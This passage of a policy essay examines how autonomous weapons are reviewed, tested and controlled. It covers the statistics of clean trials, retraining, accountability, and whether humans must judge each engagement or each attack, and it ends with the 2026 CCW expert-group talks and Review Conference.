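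The truck munition would need both approvals. A version that attacked only trucks an operator had selected would not need them, because it would be semi-autonomous. The army could not avoid the review by adding a manual mode to the autonomous version, since the rule expressly covers weapons with both modes. Commanders also need approval before using a supervised defence gun outside the terms of its exemption from the review.

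The procedure has two weaknesses. First, the directive sets no maximum error rate. Its standard is that the probability of unintended engagements be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission objectives, and officials decide what those levels are. Second, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized as a loophole carried over from the first edition.

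It is also unclear how much difference the procedure has made in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no weapon had needed review in almost seven years, or those that did had received waivers. The Pentagon may have reviewed several since, but no weapon is known to have failed, so it is hard to judge how strict the review is.

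### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the testers drive 300 civilian vehicles past the truck munition, one at a time, and its software mistakes none of them for an army truck. This result supports a much weaker claim than the error rate of zero that the supplier might be tempted to advertise.

If the software mistakes a share *p* of civilian vehicles for army trucks, the chance that *n* independent trials show no mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that the result does not rule out at 95 percent confidence, the testers set this chance to 5 percent:

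*(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01*

They can therefore claim, at 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 percent. This means that if the true rate were 1 percent or higher, a test of this size would come out clean no more than about one time in twenty. For a clean test, dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence.

| True rate of false matches | Chance that 300 trials show none |
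|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 200 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |

Software that misidentifies one vehicle in 200 would complete 300 trials without an error more than one time in five. If the testers see one mistake in 300 trials, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6 percent.

At an error rate of one percent, the two-hour search in the earlier example had a 33 percent chance of at least one wrong match. The commander could face that risk even if the test report showed no mistakes. To support a rate below one in a thousand, which would lower the risk to about 4 percent, the testers would need to test the system on about 3,000 vehicles without a mistake. To support a rate below one in ten thousand, they would need about 30,000 vehicles.

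The arithmetic also assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the testers used ten models of vehicle and drove each past the munition 30 times. If the software always treats a given model in the same way, they have in effect run only ten trials, and a result with no errors supports only an error rate below about 26 percent. They would have learned more from 300 different vehicles, each driven past once.

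A further assumption is that combat resembles the test. If only 30 of the 300 vehicles drove past in snow, the limit for snow is about 10 percent, however well the software did in sunshine. If none had a tarpaulin over its load, the test provides no direct evidence of how the software performs when one does. Refugees may use vehicles that the testers did not think to include, and the enemy will look for conditions in which the software fails. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, as the directive's requirement for realistic countermeasures suggests, but they cannot randomly sample what a real enemy will try.

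The choice of trials matters just as much. A test in which the munition finds and hits 300 army trucks on an empty range may prove that it is effective, but cannot show whether it would mistake something else for an army truck, because there was nothing else on the range to hit.

Simulation makes large numbers of tests affordable, and for a simple weapon with fixed rules it can be informative. But testing a munition against 30,000 simulated vehicles is only as good as the simulator's reproduction of real ones. Stop Killer Robots warned that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. Goussac and Boulanin are less categorical. They say that formal methods, which prove mathematically how a program behaves, are hard to apply to machine learning, and that simulations and operational tests only partly show how it fails. When a test reveals a failure,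 engineers may also be unable to find its cause.

The draft report that the expert group discussed in the summer of 2026 included requirements that weapons be tested in realistic and variable operational environments, and that they identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. The ICRC called these requirements essential to meaningful control. Because the test environments would have to vary, 300 passes by the same car on the same afternoon would not be enough. As with the American directive, someone would still have to decide what level of reliability is adequate.

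### From the test report to the crew

A commander benefits from a test only if its findings reach her. Suppose testers discover that the munition confuses the army truck with a particular milk tanker when both are muddy. The finding can go into the manual, the training course and the planning software, which might warn anyone planning a search near a dairy. If it stays in an annex that only the program office reads, the person launching the munition won't know about the tanker.

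The American directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities and in exercising judgment over its use. The services must also review training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. Combatant commanders must use the weapon consistently with its design, testing and certification. The UN draft of December 2025 similarly recommends training on what the weapon can and cannot do in the circumstances where the army expects to use it.

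A course certificate doesn't show that a trainee understands the weapon. Instructors could check this by giving her a mission outside the tested conditions and seeing whether she refuses it. For example, they might show her a report of tests on dry summer roads and ask her to plan a search in January. Telling trainees that the munition has "passed its tests" could do harm, since the West Point cadets followed advice more readily when told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

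At deployment, the commander turns all of this into orders. She has the best information about the area but usually the least time. She can shorten the weapon's search or decide not to launch it, but she can't add an abort function or retrain the software. If she sends a munition tested over steppe into a town, the legal opinion and test results no longer apply, even if the weapon works as before.

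### Updates and retraining

Goussac and Boulanin write that Ukraine's experience suggests an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy adapts. Armies therefore want to change a weapon's software quickly. Before a system is fielded, the American directive requires tests to have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

Old test results may not apply after a change to the system. They probably still apply if engineers correct a spelling mistake on the operator's screen, but retraining the recognition software can change what the weapon attacks. Suppose the enemy starts hiding trucks under nets, and the supplier retrains the software on pictures of netted trucks. It now finds more of them, but it may also have become more likely to attack farm vehicles carrying hay under nets. The 300 clean trials were run on the old version, so they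 don't measure this risk. If the supplier retrains the software once a month and the testers repeat the trials each time, they need 3,600 passes a year just to keep supporting the claim of less than 1 percent.

Engineers can reduce the cost of retesting by replaying recorded sensor data to each new version of the software, which catches many of the errors that an update introduces. These tests become less informative if the engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same recordings, so testers need new recordings that the supplier has not seen.

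The American directive requires appropriate testing after changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The UN draft likewise calls for a legal review of modifications with "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because the word could be interpreted too permissively.

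Some threshold for a new legal review makes sense, because lawyers who had to review every corrected typing error would soon stop reading carefully. But with machine learning, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, and testing may be the only way to find out whether the effect is significant. A workable rule might require tests after every change to the recognition software, and a new legal review whenever the results differ from those the lawyers relied on. The army would also have to record which version each munition carries. Otherwise a unit could launch twelve munitions from two batches under a legal opinion that covers only half of them.

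### If everyone decided something, who is responsible?

Suppose the truck munition hits a bus and kills the passengers. The officer who wrote the requirement asked for a weapon against trucks. The supplier's engineers met the contract. The testers reported 300 clean trials and noted that few of the vehicles were buses. The lawyers approved the weapon for open country, and the commander relied on them. Each of these people can blame another, and perhaps none of them did anything terrible.

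The more people share control over a weapon across its whole life, the smaller each person's contribution looks. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is a serious objection to spreading control so widely. Frequent updates make the problem worse. Goussac and Boulanin warn that iterative procurement might fragment accountability unless it is clear who is responsible at each decision point.

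Defenders of control over the whole life cycle reply that military law already assigns responsibility through the chain of command. A commander who orders an attack is responsible for that decision, whatever the software does afterwards. Under command responsibility, superiors are also liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. So if a commander learns that her unit has been launching munitions over a crowded road, against the lawyers' restriction, and she lets it continue, she cannot blame the software.

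But a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so its error alone does not make a superior liable under the doctrine of command responsibility. War crimes also generally require intent or knowledge, or in some cases recklessness, so a commander who honestly relied on a test report that turned out to be wrong has probably committed none. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, which matters to the victims' families but doesn't satisfy anyone who thinks a particular person must answer for each death.

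Documented decisions fill part of the gap. If every stage leaves a signed record, investigators can compare what people knew with what they did, and trace a failure of "the system" to decisions by named people. They might find that the lawyers had excluded roads and the commander ignored this, or that the supplier had retrained the software the week before and the program office had skipped the tests.

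The UN draft states that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and it requires states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations. Relying on internal mechanisms is a weakness, because an army that investigates itself may be reluctant to publish an embarrassing record.

The evidence may also be hard to obtain. Investigators need the software version, the target profile, the mission limits and the sensor data that produced the match. The launch unit can store the first three, but a munition without a radio link keeps the sensor data on board and usually destroys much of it on impact. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code on the drone's computer, but an army can hardly rely on that. Designing a weapon for radio silence therefore makes it harder both to stop an attack and to establish responsibility for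 it.

Sometimes the records will show that everyone did their job. An official accepted a 1 percent error rate for good military reasons, and the strike on the bus was one of those errors. This is only partly like the failure of a shell with a faulty fuze, which people usually treat as an accident, because the official knew the weapon would misidentify some targets and accepted this in advance. She may not be guilty of a crime, but she can be required to explain why she accepted that rate.

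For that to work, somebody has to see the whole file, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition implies. An army could have one official read the test failures and legal restrictions before signing for the weapon as a whole, and sign again after each major update. This would help only if the official had time to read the file and the authority to refuse.

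## Each engagement or earlier: when people must decide

An official approves a weapon as a whole months before anyone uses it. A commander launches it minutes or hours before it strikes, and an operator who approves the strike does so seconds before. Governments disagree about which of these people must make the decision to use force. Some want a person to judge each engagement, while others think a commander's judgment of the attack before launch is enough. Several scholars would let the requirement vary with the weapon and its surroundings.

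### A judgment on each engagement

The practical argument for deciding late is that people know more by then, including what earlier strikes have achieved. Suppose ten enemy tanks block a road, and destroying the first three opens it. The eighth tank is retreating past a farmhouse, so hitting it gains little but endangers the family inside. A commander who judges proportionality before launch has to make one judgment that covers both the first tank and the eighth.

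The moral argument would remain even if forecasts were perfect. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that a human should make the decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. At the expert group's last session, the Holy See's delegate quoted Pope Leo XIV's view that moral judgment can never be reduced to a machine's calculation, according to a Korean campaigner who attended and wrote about it for OhmyNews in *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*.

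Even if software would have hit the same tank, one advantage of a human gunner is that she can choose not to fire. The law usually permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants but doesn't require them to, so she may spare a crew that is plainly trying to get home. Software that compares a signal with a profile would attack that crew if the signal matched.

Critics object that if morality required a judgment about each victim, armies would have to give up many lawful weapons. An artillery battery that shells a trench, for example, kills people whom nobody on its side has seen, and few would call the attack immoral for that reason alone. Supporters can make the narrower claim that the gunners at least chose the trench and had a reason to strike it, whereas nobody chooses the particular object when a weapon searches for its own targets. This claim is more plausible, but under it, people must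 decide about each target rather than each person. It also seems less compelling when a commander has confined the search to one field that contains only enemy tanks.

Requiring a person to approve each engagement would in effect prohibit armed forces from using any weapon autonomously, including the guns that protect ships, unless there were exceptions. Many campaigners would welcome that result for weapons that target people. But if operators approve attacks out of habit, a rule that required only their approval could slow decisions while providing few of the benefits of human judgment.

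### A judgment on each attack

The legal case for an earlier decision starts from the wording of the First Additional Protocol. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, and the duty of precaution in Article 57 also applies to attacks. Neither article mentions engagements. The proportionality rule compares *expected* harm with *anticipated* advantage, so it applies to a forecast. Singapore's delegate at the United Nations defended the word "anticipated" in the draft on the same ground, saying that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction.

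On this view, a commander has made the decision the law requires once she has chosen the type of target, set the mission limits and reasonably foreseen the weapon's effects, even if she can't identify the specific vehicle the weapon will hit.

The ICRC, which usually wants stricter rules than most governments, accepts part of this. Its delegate told the same meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", a position the delegate also attributed to Switzerland, Ireland and France. The delegate said the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC therefore allows a decision before launch, but only if the commander can foresee and limit what will happen in that attack.

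Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how armed forces choose their targets, concluded in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that control is distributed across an organization and over time, and that the debate concentrates too much on one operator and one weapon. NATO's targeting process has six phases. Commanders set objectives, staff develop targets and analyze which weapons would suit them, a commander decides and assigns forces, a unit plans and carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result. By the time a pilot takes off, other people may have identified the target, compared it with a no-strike list and estimated the civilian harm. A pilot who then drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud never sees the target and has very little control over the strike, although it may be among the most carefully considered of the war.

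Ekelhof's account describes planned air strikes convincingly, but in those strikes somebody has examined the particular target. Armies use a faster procedure, called dynamic targeting, for targets that appear during an operation. People find, identify and track an object before someone authorizes the strike. An autonomous weapon takes over these steps. The organization around it may have set the objectives, tested the software and chosen the area, but none of its members has looked at the target. Ekelhof's account therefore shows that people far from the trigger can exercise control, but not that enough control remains when software examines the target in their place.

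### A requirement that depends on the weapon

In his 2016 chapter *Staying in the Loop*, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, divided human supervision of weapons into five levels and judged which were acceptable.

| Level | What the software and the person do | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable, and the ideal |
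| 2 | Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if she has the time and information to deliberate |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable, because it invites automation bias |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable, because it leaves even less room for doubt |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

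Level 3 is what many officials mean by a human "in the loop", so Sharkey is stricter than most governments that use the phrase. He distrusts giving the operator a single proposal because accepting it is the easiest response. A list at least makes her compare options, though she may still pick the best one when none is a lawful target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt a slightly modified version of this scale in their normative model but object to prescribing the same level for every weapon. Level 1 would leave a ship defenceless against missiles, while level 4 would be too lax for a munition that seeks out vehicles in a town. They choose between levels by considering three purposes of human control. It provides a fail-safe, because a person can prevent a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack. It also ensures that somebody meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility, and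 that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

They then propose "if–then" rules that set the level of human control according to the facts of a mission, such as whether the weapon is defending or attacking, what it may target, whether civilians live in the area, and whether it learns or coordinates with other weapons. Levels 1 and 2 apply by default. A weapon may operate with less human control only if states have agreed internationally on an exception for it, and the obvious candidate is level 4 for guns that shoot down incoming missiles. In a related article, Amoroso and Tamburrini leave open the possibility of level 5, but only where the area and duration of the operation are so tightly limited that targeting decisions can still be reliably traced to the operators.

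The model resembles the UN's "context-appropriate" standard, but it reverses the burden of proof by requiring a state that wants less control to persuade other states first. This closes the most obvious loophole in the UN phrase. Military powers are unlikely to accept the model, mainly because a government with a new defensive weapon would need its rivals' consent. Another problem is that the rules classify a mission before launch, and a mission that begins over empty fields may end over a village.

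### Six hours over the front

An invented case shows where these positions lead. A commander sends an armed, unpiloted aircraft to patrol a sector 20 kilometers long and 10 kilometers wide for six hours. It carries four missiles, and its software attacks armored vehicles. Reconnaissance at dawn has found an enemy company in the sector and nobody in its only village. The aircraft then finds three vehicles:

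- After 30 minutes, a tank in an open field.
- After 2 hours and 40 minutes, a troop carrier parked in the village, to which several families returned half an hour earlier.
- After 5 hours and 10 minutes, a troop carrier driving out to collect the dead under a local truce that both sides agreed on half an hour earlier.

All three match the target profile, so the software will attack them unless somebody prevents it.

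If an operator must judge each engagement, she can approve the strike on the tank and refuse the other two. To do this, she needs a working link each time, a picture clear enough to show the families, and word from headquarters about the truce. If the enemy is jamming the link when the aircraft finds the tank, she cannot approve the strike and the tank gets away.

If the commander decides everything at dawn, the tank causes no difficulty. Her responsibility for the strike in the village depends on what she could have foreseen. If families had returned every morning that week, she should have excluded the village from the search area, which would have protected them even without a link to the aircraft. She could not have foreseen the truce, and she has to recall the aircraft when she hears of it. If she cannot reach the aircraft, it may carry out an attack that breaks the truce her side agreed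 to.

The patrol as she launched it is at level 5, which Sharkey rejects. Requiring an operator to approve each target that the software proposes would move it to level 3, which would satisfy many armies but not Sharkey. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require more control, because the aircraft is used to attack, roams over a large area and may reach people's homes. They could accept less control if states had agreed on an exception, which is easier to imagine for warships on the open sea.

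Better planning could have saved the families in the village, so their case only partly supports deciding late. The truce does call for a decision after launch, but one order to suspend the patrol would be enough, without anyone approving every strike. The moral argument for judging each engagement is separate, because it applies even to the tank in the field.

### How long and how wide is one attack?

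The commander's decision at dawn is enough under the legal argument only if the whole patrol is a single attack. If each engagement is a separate attack, she has to plan or decide upon three attacks, and at dawn she knew about none of the three situations. Requiring a judgment on each attack would then be almost the same as requiring one on each engagement.

The table compares three ways of dividing the patrol, on the assumption that a person makes a fresh judgment at the start of each attack, with current information and a working link.

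| One attack is | Human judgments | Greatest age of the information at a strike | Carrier in the village | Carrier under the truce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engagement | 3 | A few minutes | Spared | Spared |
| One hour of patrol | 6 | 1 hour | Hit | Spared |
| The whole patrol | 1 | 6 hours | Hit | Hit |

The hourly judgment has mixed results. When the commander renews the mission after two hours, the village is still empty, and the aircraft finds the carrier there before she looks again. The truce begins 20 minutes before the fifth-hour renewal, so she learns of it in time. Both changes come half an hour before the aircraft finds the vehicle, but a renewal protects people only if it happens to fall between the change and the strike.

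Existing law sets no maximum length for an attack, but it partly limits how wide an area one attack can cover. Article 51 forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. An army therefore can't treat a whole town as one target just because tanks stand in several of its streets. The rule doesn't apply to tanks scattered over open country, where most of this patrol takes place.

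Some states' interpretation of the Protocol favors larger attacks. When Britain and several other countries ratified it, they declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the whole attack, not of isolated parts. This is reasonable for a coordinated operation, in which a diversion may achieve nothing by itself, but it could obscure a bad strike by an autonomous patrol. Suppose three missiles destroy tanks in empty fields and the fourth hits a broken-down carrier beside a shelter, with five expected civilian deaths. The fourth strike is probably excessive on its own, but the five deaths may look acceptable when weighed against all four destroyed vehicles. The duty to take feasible precautions should still lead the commander to leave that strike out, but at dawn she does not know that the patrol will make it.

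A better limit would depend on how quickly the commander's information goes out of date. At 30 kilometers per hour, an armored vehicle can cross the length of the sector in 40 minutes. After that, the commander can tell almost nothing from the dawn reconnaissance about where any particular vehicle is. A rule could require a new human judgment whenever the information behind the last one is out of date. The interval might be days for bunkers and a few minutes for vehicles near a village. Such a rule would be harder to evade than a general reference to context, though an army might renew its missions as mechanically as a tired operator approves targets.

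### The chair's question

Diplomats in Geneva faced the timing problem for most of the expert group's last mandate. In 2023 the CCW's member states told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2025). The group met for ten days in each of the following three years. Its chair, In den Bosch, introduced the rolling text at the second session of 2024.

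In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked delegations whether compliance with humanitarian law always required human judgment and control at the stages of selection and engagement, or whether in some systems or situations people could exercise it "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the system selects and engages a target. He also asked which factors should determine the amount and timing of human judgment and control. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that delegations were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that September.

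The December 2025 draft left the chair's question open. The GGE on LAWS wanted a human to assess legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions". An operator could assess these effects as the weapon selects a target, or a commander could do so the evening before. Another clause extended judgment and control across the weapon's life cycle. Supporters of early control could read this as permission to rely on design and testing, but their opponents could answer that the life cycle also includes the strike.

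### The last week of the expert group

By late August 2026 the chair had proposed wording under which people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh feared that human involvement might become "merely remote or procedural" and wanted judgment to stay connected to the circumstances in which the weapon applies force. Canada said that people could exercise either kind of control before or during an attack, and that they had to judge which was necessary. Israel objected to the older phrase "human judgment and control" because it might suggest continuing control over the operation. In its view, people could also exercise judgment through system design, operating parameters and mission planning. These quotations and positions come from the automatic United Nations transcript.

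Delegations then argued about word order. "Human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer described control. Britain favored the change, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that armed forces need, whereas judgment about the law must remain human. According to OhmyNews, the United States led the states that wanted the new order, including Israel, Japan and South Korea. Egypt objected that a state might claim compliance merely by fitting a machine with safety devices. China, Ireland, Norway, Pakistan and Brazil preferred to put human judgment first, but the new order remained.

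In return, Ireland and Norway obtained a sentence in the final text, which OhmyNews quotes. Under it, "regardless of how control is exercised", people need to use judgment to determine the measures necessary for compliance with humanitarian law, and to implement those measures in practice. The campaigner thinks this makes commanders more responsible, for example for being able to halt a drone when civilians appear. That reading is generous, because a commander could also decide before launch that a timer and a search boundary are the necessary measures, install both and consider the requirement met. The sentence does make it harder to treat a legal opinion as sufficient if nobody acts on it.

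A smaller change of wording affects the patrol. The definition of autonomous weapons excludes some systems if people have assigned them a "specific group of targets". OhmyNews reports that the ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead, because an army might describe everyone who matches a profile as a specific group. Their wording was not adopted, but the chair's recorded explanation that personnel must have determined the group themselves should prevent the worst abuse. Even so, if the commander at dawn orders an attack on the company that her scouts found, her army could argue that she has determined the group. The aircraft might then fall outside the definition for that mission, even though its software picks the vehicles.

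The delegations spent most of the last day in closed meetings. The formal date of adoption is 4 September, but the talks ended early the next morning, after the chair had recommended stopping the clock.

According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said before the adoption that, in Turkey's understanding, the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. She also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Few delegations were demanding constant control, and even Norway had denied asking for it. Whether control may end at launch is more contested, and Turkey's statement does not rule that out.

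Russia's position gives states even more freedom. Its delegation told the preparatory meeting a week later that each government chooses the form of human control, which would also let each government choose when people must decide. Russia could then treat a launch order as sufficient control over a six-hour patrol, and other states would have no common rule to cite against it.

Austria blamed a few delegations for the late deletions and told the United Nations meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, and lists some of the deletions. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

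These deletions weaken the case for deciding early. Compared with an operator who examines each target, a commander who decides six hours before a strike depends more on engineers to make the weapon predictable and on testers to show that it is reliable. Governments that want to rely on early control therefore have the strongest reason to keep requirements for predictability and reliability. Removing ethical considerations also leaves less in the text for those who want a moral decision about each killing to cite. But the chair told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, and Turkey's statement shows that legal reviews also remained.

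### The Review Conference

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria had warned that another mandate for discussion would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations.

Support for negotiating a treaty had grown. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members ready to negotiate, and by early September there were 70, a majority of the 128. But the CCW decides by consensus, and the talks ran through the night and ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report that Russia had obstructed tougher limits and drawn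 out the talks, and that the United States did not support binding rules either. Ukraine, which uses drones with AI targeting on a large scale, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol.

The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, in the wording of an Associated Press story on WFTV. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument commits states to producing a text, which is more than another exchange of views, but not to accepting that text as law.

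The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. According to Anews, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

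China had been less definite. At the September preparatory meeting, it supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate", a phrase that leaves room for a binding treaty without requiring one.

Even if the group recommends a binding protocol in 2028, the CCW's members can adopt it only by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and a treaty negotiated elsewhere would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined it.
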